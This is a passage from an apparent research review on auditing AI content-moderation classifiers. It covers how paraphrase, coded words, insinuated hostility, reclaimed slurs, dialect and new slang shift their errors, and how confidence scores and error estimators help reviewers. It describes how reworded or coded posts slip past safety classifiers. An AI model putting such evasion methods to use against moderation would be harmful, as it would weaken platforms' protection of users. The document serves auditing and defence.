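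This dependence on group names may explain both kinds of error. A service that reacts strongly to a group's usual name will flag harmless posts that contain it and may miss hateful posts that call the group something else. An auditor who saw the attributions for the false positives could have predicted the misses. The definitions of hate would not have helped, because they don't show how heavily the score depends on a name.

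### What a merged benchmark can't separate

*GuardEval* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 existing datasets and tested moderation models on about 6,700 examples. OpenAI's moderation service scored an F1 of 0.64 on users' prompts, and Llama Guard scored 0.61. WildGuard scored 0.28, although it had scored 0.89 on its own developers' test. A model that Machlovi and colleagues trained on the combined data scored 0.83.

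These low scores don't measure the effect of rewording, because GuardEval has no plain and altered versions of the same post. Its sources also followed different policies, and Machlovi and colleagues kept the original labels instead of having people relabel the examples. One prompt, which asks for a dictionary of terms related to domestic violence in Paris, is labeled unsafe in GuardEval under "Needs Caution". Llama Guard has no such category and classified the prompt as safe. Someone who had read Llama Guard's categories would have predicted that result, and it may not be an error under Llama Guard's own policy. Machlovi and colleagues didn't collect explanations for the models' classifications, which might have shown whether a model misread a prompt or applied a different rule.

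Machlovi and colleagues also ran some of the models on HateCheck. Llama Guard 3 reached an F1 of 0.82, and OpenAI's service reached 0.80. The paper reports only overall scores, so we can't tell whether these newer models handle misspellings better than the systems of 2020 did.

### Paraphrases

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested two sizes each of Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma. A small language model answered prompts from ToxiGen, rephrased each answer several times, and discarded any version it judged to have a different meaning. The researchers measured how often at least one rephrasing changed the moderation model's verdict.

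Rephrasing an answer changed the verdict in 36 to 75% of cases when a moderation model had been confident that the original was unsafe, but in less than 1% when it had been confident that the original was safe. An auditor could therefore use the models' scores and past behaviour to forecast that ordinary paraphrasing will cause more false negatives than false positives. This forecast doesn't come from the policy, which applies equally to every version of an answer. Pinneri and Louizos collected no explanations.

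The exact rates for unsafe answers are uncertain. Judging by figures such as 35.71% (5 out of 14), each may come from a few dozen answers or fewer. Some rephrasings may also have softened an answer enough to make "safe" the right verdict. *Style Over Substance* (2026), which tests models that judge whether chatbots' replies are harmful, uses a stricter method. It leaves the reply intact, adds wording around it, and counts a changed verdict only if the first one was right. It also runs the same text twice to see how often the verdict changes by chance.

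Unusual styles caused more false alarms than ordinary paraphrases did. Pinneri and Louizos had answers rewritten in styles such as legal jargon and pirate talk. Among answers confidently rated safe, the verdict changed for 6.5% with the larger Llama Guard and 18.9% with the larger Granite Guardian, compared with 0.25% and 0.06% for ordinary paraphrases. The researchers then trained the models to give paraphrases the same score. In the new styles, this training reduced changed verdicts among answers confidently rated unsafe, but the rates among those confidently rated safe rose to 10.0% and 26.9%, although the researchers report that the benefit carried over. An operator who adopted this training to catch reworded violations might remove more harmless posts written in an unusual style.

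Rewording the instructions can also change which kind of error a model makes. In one test in *Safety-Flag* (2026), OLMo-2-7B, a small general model, missed 16% of violations and wrongly flagged 9% of harmless texts. With reworded instructions, it missed 4% and wrongly flagged 14%. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" had a much larger effect on another benchmark, where the same model went from missing 80% of violations to missing 2%, but from wrongly flagging 3% of harmless texts to wrongly flagging 73%. As with the rewordings that Palla and colleagues tried, a reader could not predict these changes from the policy's meaning.

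### Coded words

Restaurant reviews provide a harmless way to study coded language. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, collected 7,744 Chinese reviews from Google Maps, of which 900 contained coded words. The title comes from a review that plays on how the Chinese for "not tasty", said quickly, sounds like the words for "newspaper eat". Coded reviews are rare; the researchers found only 19 among 5,391 restaurant reviews.

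The researchers asked five general models to predict each reviewer's star rating. They tested the original coded reviews, versions with the coded words masked, and versions with those words replaced by their intended meaning. The table shows the mean squared error, so lower numbers are better.

| Model | Coded | Coded words masked | Decoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
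| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.80 | 1.16 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.90 | 1.60 | 1.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.30 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Decoding the words improved every model's predictions except DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's predictions became much worse when the words were removed, so it was probably already interpreting many of them correctly. Qwen and Llama made better predictions with the coded words removed than with them left in, which suggests that they misinterpreted the words. The restatement check should find this kind of error, although predicting star ratings isn't the same as applying a moderation policy.

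In another task, the models had to identify the type of code and briefly explain their answer. Wan and colleagues scored the answers but not the explanations, so their results don't show whether the explanations revealed the misreadings or changed when the answers did.

*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) tested seven models on altered statements about COVID-19, with separate tests for recovering their meaning and for flagging them as misinformation. GPT-4o-mini usually recovered respelled words and still flagged the statements, but it often failed to recover code words. It sometimes flagged those statements anyway, presumably because the other words were enough to identify the misinformation. When a model restates a post wrongly, an auditor should therefore forecast a higher risk of error but not treat an error as certain. Judging whether the restatement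 of a coded word is right may also require a reader who knows the group that uses it, as with community slang and reclaimed slurs.

### Hostility left implicit

A post can state a shared value, make a claim about a group, and leave readers to conclude that the group should be excluded. In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) used a language model to turn 4,745 hateful posts into arguments of this kind. They then made two subtler versions, one with an indirect name for the group and one with the hostility hidden behind disclaimers and insinuation. The table gives the share that models flagged as hateful and, for a sample of 500 cases, the share that human annotators judged to be valid examples of implicit hate.

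| | Original | Argument | Group named indirectly | Hostility insinuated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | 76.8% | 43.5% | 32.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.6% | 70.4% | 49.4% | 49.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.7% | 48.9% | 28.6% | 10.7% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 82.2% | 61.1% | 37.0% | 10.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 71.2% | 16.5% | 5.2% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 57.9% | 27.7% | 70.8% | 42.1% |
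| Judged valid by annotators | – | 85.0% | 76.0% | 64.0% |

The annotators' figures suggest that a careful reader would flag only about 64% of the insinuating posts, but the average model flags far fewer than that. Qwen3Guard flagged many more posts when they named the group indirectly, which an auditor would not have predicted from its policy or the other models' results. The main test contains no harmless posts, so it can't show whether Qwen3Guard understood the indirect names or just reacted to their tone.

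*Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) found a similar contrast between datasets. The average F1 was 0.98 on a dataset it describes as explicit, but scores were as low as 0.45 on implicit or context-dependent categories. SoftHateBench's design is more informative because each subtle post has an explicit counterpart.

Su and colleagues also tested whether three general models failed to recognise hostility or failed to infer it. They added the missing step of the argument to the prompt, such as a statement that the group harms the community. This raised the share of insinuating posts that Qwen3-4B flagged from 23.0% to 92.4%. The researchers conclude that the models mostly fail to infer the unstated step. This is plausible, but the added sentence is itself hostile, so the model may have flagged that sentence instead. The 92.4% is also well above the share of posts that annotators considered valid,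 which was 64%. A stronger test would have the model write the missing step itself, and would include harmless arguments to check whether it adds hostility that isn't there.

Some of the misses may be correct under the models' own policies. Su and colleagues call these posts "policy-compliant" because they contain no slurs or threats, and a model whose policy forbids only those should allow them. Llama Guard's definition is broader, and careful readers might disagree about whether a post that calls for restrictions on a group in the name of public safety "demeans" its members. An auditor could identify such gaps by reading the policy before running the model. The general chatbots were instructed not to explain their answers, so it is unclear from the results whether they missed the insinuation or detected it and classified it as allowed.

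## Slang, dialect and reclaimed slurs

Suppose a running club's forum bans insults about age, and members over 70 have called themselves "the old crocks" for years. One post reads, "Old crocks at the front again on Sunday." It is a friendly boast if a 74-year-old member wrote it, but an insult if it came from a younger runner who has spent the week complaining about slow starters. Neither writer has disguised anything, but a moderation model that receives only the text can't distinguish the two cases.

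Slang, dialect and reclaimed slurs are a community's ordinary language. To judge a post that uses them, a reader has to know something about the speaker or the community that the post doesn't state. Disguised posts are different, because the right verdict is usually clear once a reader decodes them.

| Language | What a reader has to know | Likely error if a model relies on the usual sense of the words |
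|---|---|---|
| Insult reclaimed by its targets | who is speaking | false positive |
| Dialect | how speakers of the dialect normally talk | false positive |
| New slang with a hostile meaning | what the word has come to mean | false negative |

Anyone could make the forecasts in the last column without reading a policy, so a stated policy helps to predict these errors only if forecasts based on it are more accurate.

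### How community members judge reclaimed slurs

People *reclaim* a slur when they take a word meant to insult them and use it with pride or as banter among themselves. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (an insult for gay men) and the b-word (an insult for women). Their 21 annotators belonged to the communities these slurs target and came from networks of AI researchers. The annotators saw only the text of each post.

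The annotators judged whether the slur was reclaimed, assuming that the author belonged to the community. They also said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech, first if the author belonged to the community and then if not. For posts containing the n-word, Perspective API's scores for attacks on identity differed by an average of 0.42 from the share of annotators who would want the post reported if the author was Black, and by 0.14 if the author was not.

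The annotators also disagreed with one another about whether a slur was reclaimed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.211 for the b-word, 0.096 for the f-word and −0.025 for the n-word. Missing context was one cause. One annotator recognised a reference to Beyoncé in a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment", while another saw nonsense. Personal history also mattered. One trans interviewee didn't reclaim the f-word because they thought it belonged more to gay men.

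Chance and colleagues regard this disagreement as a real feature of how communities understand the words. Many of these posts therefore have no agreed label for an auditor to measure a model against.

### An audit of nine systems

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Christina Chance and Kai-Wei Chang tested eight language-model systems on the same 300 posts. Four were general-purpose models: GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildLlama. The others were ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation. Perspective API was the comparison. At least five community members labelled each post. A majority labelled about 59% of the posts as reclaimed, and the researchers counted the rest as derogatory.

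They measured each system's agreement with the majority vote using Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A model that called a random 59% of the posts reclaimed would agree with the majority on 51.6% of them. A model that called the same share reclaimed but agreed with the majority on 66% would have a kappa of (0.66 − 0.516) / (1 − 0.516) = 0.30. Across all the posts, the systems' kappas ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Calling every post reclaimed would have matched the majority on 59% of them. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better than that, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt.

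WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, so the dozen or so posts it allowed must all have been derogatory. Its accuracy was 37%, lower than the 41% or so it would have reached by flagging all 300 posts. Its developers designed it to screen requests to chatbots, and this result is weak evidence of how well it does that job, but it does show that platforms shouldn't use it on social-media posts of this kind.

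The researchers had to convert the systems' different outputs into the same two labels. They counted a post as derogatory if Llama Guard called it unsafe, if WildGuard called it a harmful request, or if ShieldGemma's probability of a violation was above 0.5. If a system flagged a post for some other reason, such as a threat, the researchers would still count that as a judgement about the slur. The systems also all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

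Agreement was highest on the b-word and lowest on the n-word, where nearly every kappa was negative and the best was 0.04. Chance and Chang conclude that the systems fail most on language reclaimed within Black communities. The kappas are weak evidence for this, because the annotators agreed no better than chance about the n-word, so even another member of the community would probably have scored close to zero against their majority vote. With 100 posts per slur, each kappa also has a margin of error of about ±0.2. Perspective's scores are better evidence of unequal treatment, because Perspective gave every n-word post at least 0.40, whatever the post expressed.

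The source of the posts complicates the comparison between slurs. DynaHate supplied 141 of the 300 posts: 65 for the b-word, 44 for the n-word and 32 for the f-word. People wrote its texts to fool a hate-speech classifier, so these texts have no ordinary speaker whose community could settle the meaning.

The "reclaimed" labels are also correct only if the author belongs to the community. When Chance and colleagues asked about the same posts without that assumption, 58.5% of the answers called the slur derogatory. A system may therefore flag one of these posts because it treats the author as an outsider, even if it interprets the words correctly.

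### Forecasting from the policies

The audit can be used to test roughly how well policy text supports forecasts, although nobody recorded forecasts beforehand. The forecasts in this table are based on the annotators' assumption that the author belongs to the community.

| System | Relevant wording | Forecast for reclaimed slurs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | forbids racial slurs, allows positive references to a protected group | flagged, above all the n-word | too many flagged, with fairly even performance across slurs |
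| Llama Guard 3 | content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" for personal characteristics | allowed | often flagged, above all the f-word and n-word |
| Omni-Moderation | content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate", or harassing language | mostly allowed | often given raised scores |
| WildGuard | a category name with no definition | none possible | all flagged |

The forecast for ShieldGemma is right about the direction of the errors, but the policy's wording may not have caused them. If the phrase "racial slurs" were responsible, ShieldGemma should have done much worse on the n-word than on the other two slurs, which aren't racial. Yet without added definitions, its F1 varied less between slurs than any other moderation system's. An auditor could test whether the phrase caused the errors by deleting it and running the posts again, as in the rule-removal probe.

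The forecast for Llama Guard is wrong. A member of a community who uses a reclaimed slur with pride isn't demeaning anyone, so the post shouldn't be flagged under a faithful reading of the definition. But Llama Guard put nearly everything it flagged in its hate category, whether the use was reclaimed or derogatory. Someone who assumed the author was an outsider would have forecast the flags correctly from the same definition. The definition doesn't specify which assumption to make, and a reader can notice this omission before running the model.

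Omni-Moderation also made the opposite error, giving many derogatory b-word posts hate scores close to zero even though its definition of hate includes hatred based on gender.

A forecaster who assumed, without reading any policies, that moderation systems flag reclaimed slurs would have been broadly right about all four. In this test, that assumption predicted the systems' behaviour better than their policies did, though the policies still help an auditor recognise the flags as errors.

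### What the models' reasons revealed

Chance and Chang also collected reasons from the four general models and Omni-Moderation. They compared the reasons using BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning and is close to 1 for similar texts. Every pair of models scored above 0.9, even though their verdicts often differed. A reader would therefore struggle to use the gist of two models' reasons to predict how their verdicts differ. But BERTScore tends to be high for any two short English texts on the same subject, so the reasons may have been less alike than the scores suggest.

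When models called the f-word reclaimed, they often referred to LGBTQ people, but for the n-word they wrote about "communities" and "empowerment" without naming Black people. Models also sometimes cited details in the post, such as the laughing emojis Llama 3 mentioned when it called the b-word reclaimed. An auditor can add a laughing emoji to a hostile post and predict that Llama 3 will call it reclaimed. Chance and Chang list such cues but leave it to later work to establish which ones reliably go with which label.

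The reasons attributed to Omni-Moderation should be treated with particular caution. OpenAI's reference page *Moderations* lists the contents of a moderation result as categories, the types of input they apply to, scores and a flag, with no field for reasons. OpenAI's guide *Moderation* shows how a developer can have a general model write a reply and receive moderation scores alongside it. Chance and Chang mention an "integrated configuration", so a general model probably wrote both the reasons and the accompanying reclaimed-or-derogatory labels. This would explain why Omni-Moderation and GPT-4o behaved so similarly. It would also make the reasons useless for forecasting the scores, which would have come from a different model.

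### Adding definitions to the prompt

The researchers ran the general models and Omni-Moderation with two prompts. The first asked for a label, the context in which the slur appeared, and brief reasons. The second added definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory" and of eight kinds of context, and told the model to assume that the author belonged to the community. For ShieldGemma, they instead added to its policy a statement that reclaimed language isn't a violation. They left out WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 because the form of those models' output doesn't change with the prompt.

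F1 rose by 0.11 to 0.27 for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, and fell for Llama 3 and WildLlama. For every slur, Gemma 2 corrected more verdicts than it made wrong, while Llama 3 and WildLlama generally did the reverse. The general models all received the same new text, so nobody could have predicted from the text alone which of them would improve.

The improvements may not be due to the definitions. The annotators labelled the posts assuming that the author was a community member, and only the second prompt told the models to assume this. Testing a third prompt with the assumption but no definitions would show how much each contributed.

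Adding definitions did not reliably help on the harder task of choosing among the eight kinds of context. WildLlama's accuracy fell from 28% to 5%, below the 12.5% expected from random guessing, because it kept choosing the same three categories. Gemma 2's accuracy rose from 25% to 41% overall but fell from 41% to 23% on the b-word.

The definitions also changed the models' reasons. Words such as "identity", "camaraderie" and "pride" came to dominate the reasons for calling a slur reclaimed. "Reclamatory", which appears only in the second prompt, became the most characteristic word in the reasons for calling the n-word *derogatory*. Chance and Chang take this as a sign that the models repeat the definitions whichever label they give, without using them to tell reclaimed uses from derogatory ones.

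The word counts don't establish that, because a model that applied the definition properly might well write, "The post shows no reclamatory intent." Chance and Chang recognise this problem with the word "positive", which also ranked high in the reasons for derogatory labels because models noted that positive intent was absent.

The reasons also became less specific, which matters more for forecasting. Before the running club adds a definition, its model's stated reason might be that "the writer says 'us old crocks' and adds a laughing emoji". An auditor can remove either detail and predict a different verdict. After the club adds the definition, the reason might be that "the phrase expresses camaraderie and in-group identity", which contains no specific detail for the auditor to remove.

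### Did ShieldGemma get better at telling the uses apart?

ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64 after the addition to its policy. The average probability of a violation that it assigned fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that it became more lenient overall but no better at distinguishing the two.

The researchers are right that the F1 gain is poor evidence that the model can tell reclaimed slurs from other uses. They calculated F1 with "reclaimed" as the class to detect, and 59% of posts in the corpus were reclaimed, so a model can raise its score just by flagging less. A system that never flagged anything would have a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.74, higher than ShieldGemma's 0.64.

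Probability scores fell about twice as far for reclaimed posts as for derogatory ones, which widened the average gap between them by 0.07. These falls don't support the claim that discrimination between the two stayed the same. For the n-word, scores fell by 0.15 for reclaimed posts and 0.13 for derogatory ones, so the gap hardly changed. For the b-word, they fell by 0.02 and 0.05, which narrowed the gap. If each slur contributed equally, the overall averages imply that f-word scores fell by about 0.22 for reclaimed posts and hardly at all for derogatory ones.

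ShieldGemma therefore probably got better at telling the uses apart for one of the three slurs. The researchers could check this by comparing its AUROC before and after the change. They could also keep the original policy, raise the threshold until ShieldGemma allows the same number of posts as it does with the new sentence, and see whether the errors differ. The new sentence also lowered the scores of posts that the community considered derogatory, so an operator has to consider how many of these ShieldGemma might now miss.

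### Telling the model who is speaking

If the right verdict depends on the speaker, information about the speaker should help. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tested this. Nineteen teams built systems to detect reclaimed LGBTQ+ terms in 4,983 posts, each labelled by five native speakers. The table gives the best macro-F1 achieved using only the text.

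| Language | Annotators' agreement (alpha) | Reclaimed posts | Best macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.60 | 346 of 1,811 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.30 | 221 of 1,461 | 0.78 |
| English | 0.16 | 147 of 1,711 | 0.64 |

Systems did best in Italian, the language where people agreed most, but Italian also had the most reclaimed examples to learn from. A system could score well there by learning which words were usually reclaimed. In the Italian test posts, a version of one slur with two letters swapped appeared dozens of times and was always reclaimed, while only five of 456 uses of "trans" were. We expect that a system relying on this pattern would misjudge a hostile post containing the swapped spelling.

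For Italian and Spanish, teams could also use the authors' biographies. In the 24 cases where a team's system or the organisers' baseline was tested both with and without them, adding biographies lowered macro-F1 15 times and raised it by at most 0.03. Several teams blamed generic biographies such as "Music lover". Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, trained part of their system to estimate whether each author belonged to or sided with the LGBTQ+ community. In development tests, the system scored 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for a simpler model, but these differences could be due to chance.

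These results show that a short biography is a poor source of information about the speaker. Who is speaking may still matter, but getting better information might require the platform to profile its users. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities for moderation because it supports surveillance.

An auditor can instead ask labellers for two verdicts on each post, one assuming the author belongs to the community and one assuming the author is an outsider. "Keep the old crocks off the track, they're a disgrace" breaks the club's rule either way, so a model that allows it has made an error. "Old crocks at the front again" gets two different verdicts, and the auditor should report it separately as a post that labellers can't judge from the text alone.

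### Dialect

A post's dialect usually doesn't change the right verdict. In African American English, "He be working Sundays" means that he regularly works on Sundays, so a policy that allows the standard English version should allow this one. An auditor can therefore pair posts that say the same thing in different dialects and count a difference in verdict as an error.

Recent studies have found bias against dialect speakers in general-purpose models, though not in moderation tasks. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C. (2026) measured how strongly models associated racial stereotypes with tweets that had the same intent but were in different dialects. The bias became worse when the researchers named the dialect. Telling a moderation model that a post is in African American English could therefore hurt rather than help, so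 operators should test that instruction before using it.

Models showed more bias when they compared the two versions side by side, but a moderation model normally processes one post at a time. Auditors can get a better estimate of how the model will behave on a live site by running each version in a separate conversation.

Changing suppliers may not solve the problem. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports tests of ten models from several world regions. When the speaker was a prospective neighbour, nine models made more negative associations with speakers of African American English. All ten did so when the speaker was a prospective roommate. These associations might not lead a model to flag a speaker's posts, so the figures can't be converted into false positive rates.

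Hartmann and colleagues read false positives from actual moderation services and attributed 1 to 7% of them to dialect and up to 10% to reclaimed language, depending on the service. As with the figures for altered spelling, a low share may only mean that the datasets contain little such language.

### New slang

New hostile slang causes the opposite error, because the words look harmless. In *New Terms, New Toxicity*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 974 Chinese terms that have acquired a toxic meaning. For example, "Android" can now mean a person of low status, in contrast to iPhone owners. They tested moderation services and language models on 490 toxic sentences with such terms and 134 harmless sentences with other new expressions.

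| System | Toxic sentences detected |
|---|---|
| Five moderation services | 0–26% |
| GPT-4o | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% |
| Qwen3-Max | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to search the web | 93% |

Baidu's service, which scored the 0%, also detected none of the ordinary toxic sentences in a separate test, so its failure has little to do with slang. The language models' errors were nearly all false negatives. The published accuracy figures imply that each model allowed at least 93% of the harmless sentences. Those sentences seem to have been easy, since they used expressions such as "yyds" ("forever the best") that have no toxic meaning. A harder test would include a review of an Android phone, to see whether a model that has learned "Android" as an insult also flags the product.

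A hate-speech policy can't list words that don't exist yet, but an auditor can check whether a term became popular after the model's training data ended. "Spring mountain studies", a mocking term for people who scheme against others, spread after a Chinese television gala in February 2024. Qwen2.5-7B, whose training data ended in October 2023, invented a meaning for the term and allowed a sentence that used it.

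Asking a model about a term may also help predict its errors. Cui and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B to sort the terms into those it knew and those it didn't. It then missed 48% of the toxic sentences with unknown terms. It also missed 29% of those with known terms, so knowing what a word means evidently doesn't guarantee that the model will recognise an insult. Predicting an error for every toxic sentence with an unknown term would give a lift of about 1.25, a modest improvement on chance.

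Some correct verdicts came with wrong explanations. One sentence contained "ice deep underground", which in Chinese sounds like the word for "mentally ill". A version of the model trained without web search flagged the sentence, but its explanation was that the phrase belittled someone as emotionally detached. This mistake is a reason to expect errors when the phrase appears with fewer other signs of hostility.

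Web search raised detection of unknown terms from 85% to 94%, but the test favoured search because Cui and colleagues included only terms whose toxic meaning appeared on the first page of Google results. The figures therefore don't cover slang so recent that no web page explains it yet, and an auditor has to ask people who use those words what they mean.

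## Using explanations with other warning signs in live moderation

Reviewers on a live site have time to check only a small share of the model's verdicts. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimates that, even if a model chose what moderators reviewed first, large cuts in people's exposure to hateful German tweets would take roughly 1,000 moderators, and Arabic would need at least ten times as many. An operator therefore needs a way to pick out the verdicts most likely to be wrong. Explanations can help, but they take time to generate and read, so they are worth using only if they help reviewers find errors that quicker signals miss.

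### Signals that compete with explanations

| Signal | How it works | Cost per post | Likely failure on changed posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | reviewers check posts that score close to a threshold | almost none | the model is confident about a word it misreads |
| Repeated runs | the operator runs the same post several times and looks for different verdicts | one model call per run | the model misreads the post the same way each time |
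| Disagreement between models | a second model judges the post | one call per extra model | both models lack the same knowledge |
| Harmless rewording | the operator rewords the post and looks for a changed verdict | a rewrite, a check of its meaning and another call | a missed violation stays missed |
| Correctness estimator | a separate model predicts whether the verdict is right | one call, plus labelled examples to learn from | the new errors don't resemble the old ones |
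| Labelled random sample | people judge posts drawn at random | human time | it contains few errors and goes out of date |
| Explanation | a reader checks whether the reasons misstate the post or the rule | extra generated text and reading time | the reasons are fluent but wrong |

If the marketplace's model takes "addys" to mean addresses, ten runs, the number that *Knowing When to Escalate* uses, would probably repeat the mistake ten times and would cost ten times as much as one. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, five runs of a fast commercial model on the same comment typically gave toxicity probabilities that differed by only about 0.01.

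A second model helps only if it can interpret the word. Cui and colleagues found that general models varied widely in how well they understood new Chinese slang, so the operator's choice of model matters a lot.

Rewording content probably works better for finding false positives than missed violations. In Pinneri and Louizos's tests, paraphrases often changed confident "unsafe" verdicts but almost never confident "safe" ones. If the same is true of violations that a model wrongly rates safe, rewording them will seldom reveal the mistake. Nobody seems to have measured how well a change in verdict after rewording predicts moderation errors.

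### Confidence and the effect of reasoning

Confidence scores cost almost nothing, but they can be badly wrong if taken at face value. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* tested a model that costs $0.000025 per comment on 142,658 comments, each labelled with the share of human raters who called it toxic. When the model gave a 97% probability of toxicity, on average only 49% of raters agreed. On hate-speech data from another platform, its probabilities were off by an average of 29 percentage points.

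The scores still helped to choose comments for review. The study assumed that leaving up a toxic comment is five times as bad as removing a harmless one. With errors weighted this way, reviewing the least confident verdicts first reduced the error total, compared with a random order, by about a third as much as a perfect order would have.

Part of that success was a coincidence. If *p* is the true probability that a comment is toxic, the expected loss is 5*p* for leaving it up and 1 − *p* for removing it. These are equal when *p* is 1/6, or about 0.17, so the hardest decisions are near that value. The model overstated toxicity so much that its raw score of 0.5 corresponded to a true probability of about 0.24, fairly close to 0.17. After the researcher corrected the scores, reviewing comments near 0.5 was slightly worse than choosing at random. An operator should therefore calculate the break-even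 point from the losses it assigns to each kind of error and review posts near that point.

Written reasoning can make a model's confidence score less useful. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) had models classify user prompts and chatbot replies as safe or unsafe, with and without written reasoning, and recorded the probability each model assigned to "unsafe" when giving its verdict. They raised the threshold for flagging a text until each model wrongly flagged no more than 1% of safe texts. At that threshold, a Llama model trained for safety classification caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it. QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model, caught 30.6% without reasoning and 16.8% with it.

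Reasoning generally raised accuracy at the ordinary threshold, but it pushed scores towards 0 and 1. Wrong verdicts then had nearly the same scores as right ones, so no threshold could separate them. In one case, the model's estimated probability that a harmless text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. Chegini and colleagues found similar rises on average across false positives. Those averages somewhat exaggerate the effect, because every false positive ends with a high score by definition, but the recall figures don't have this problem.

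A stated confidence such as "90 out of 100" was a worse signal. On several of the nine safety benchmarks, QwQ-32B's stated confidence identified no unsafe texts at the 1% limit. In a separate test on detecting unsupported answers, averaging the scores from runs with and without reasoning did at least as well as the better of the two. An operator who wants both an explanation and a usable score could try running a moderation model twice, once with reasoning for the explanation and once without it for the score.

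### Predicting errors with a separate model

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, directly compare error signals on moderation data, which few studies do. They trained a small statistical model to predict whether a language model's moderation verdict was right. Its inputs were the probabilities of the possible answers, the language model's stated confidence, and whether the language model had answered that the evidence or the policy's definition was inconclusive.

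On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the combined predictor distinguished GPT-4o-mini's right verdicts from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.84 for the best single confidence measure. The test had about 900 verdicts, 150 of them wrong. The published scores imply that the combined predictor caught about 105 errors by sending 148 verdicts to reviewers, while one confidence measure caught about 117 by sending 331. About 71% of the combined predictor's warnings were correct, compared with 35% for the confidence measure.

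The savings that Bachar and colleagues report are much too large. They report that review cut the cost from $127 to $38, but their formula counts the saving from each caught error twice. They price a review at about 64% of an error, so 148 reviews cost as much as 95 errors and prevented about 105. The saving is therefore about 7%, not the 70% implied by the published figures. In general, review saves money only if the share of warnings that are correct exceeds the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error.

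The results were less consistent on a harder set of videos in 12 languages. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the combined predictor had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.75 for a single confidence measure. Each predictor was also trained and tested on parts of the same dataset, so the study can't show how it would perform on a new kind of post.

*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested that kind of change directly. Its method is for services whose staff may not read customers' text. The researchers collected 13 datasets of harmful requests, attempts to manipulate chatbots and harmless inputs. An estimator learned from labelled examples in 12 of them and then judged a moderation model's verdicts on the thirteenth. The researchers repeated this with each dataset as the unseen one. The most accurate estimators were versions of GPT-5.4 that received ten labelled examples, the input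 and the verdict.

The natural comparison is to assume that every verdict is right, which is correct exactly as often as the moderation model is.

| Moderation model | Its own accuracy | Best estimator's accuracy about its verdicts | Unseen datasets on which the estimator beat trusting every verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% | 11 of 13 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% | 6 of 13 |
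| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 69% | 83% | 9 of 13 |

For gpt-oss-safeguard, the best estimator caught 62% of the wrong verdicts on average, and 74% of its warnings were correct. But GPT-5.4 may have judged each input itself and called the verdict wrong whenever it disagreed, which would amount to asking a second, stronger model to moderate. Comparing the estimator with GPT-5.4 acting as the moderator would show whether the estimator had learned anything about the moderation model's weaknesses.

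The GPT-5.4 estimators gave only a yes or no, while smaller ones gave probabilities. Even the best probabilities were off by about 21 percentage points on average, so adding them up would give a poor estimate of the overall error rate. They were much better for ranking verdicts by reliability. Overall, 33 to 44% of verdicts were wrong, depending on the moderation model, but the 24 to 36% that the best estimators ranked most reliable had an error rate of at most 10%. Finding that cut-off required the correct labels for those verdicts, so an operator facing new posts would need a labelled sample to set it.

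Neither study shows whether written explanations add anything to these signals. Faulkner and colleagues didn't give their estimators any explanations, and Bachar and colleagues left measurements of the model's reasoning out of their results because reasoning inflated its confidence. A useful experiment would give the same estimator gpt-oss-safeguard's chain of thought and count how many more errors it catches.

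The advantage of an explanation over a score is that it can suggest why a verdict is wrong. Bachar and colleagues' "inconclusive" answers are very short explanations of this kind. A post goes to a senior reviewer if the model answers that evidence is missing, and to the people who write the policy if it answers that a definition is unclear. Leaving these answers out of the predictor raised costs, most clearly for two Gemini models.

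### How explanations influence reviewers

A wrong explanation can also persuade the person who is supposed to catch the error. Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*. They asked GPT-3, an early model, to explain why each of 100 tweets was hateful and, separately, why it was not. They recruited 2,400 people online and had three of them rate each combination of tweet and explanation on a five-point scale of hatefulness.

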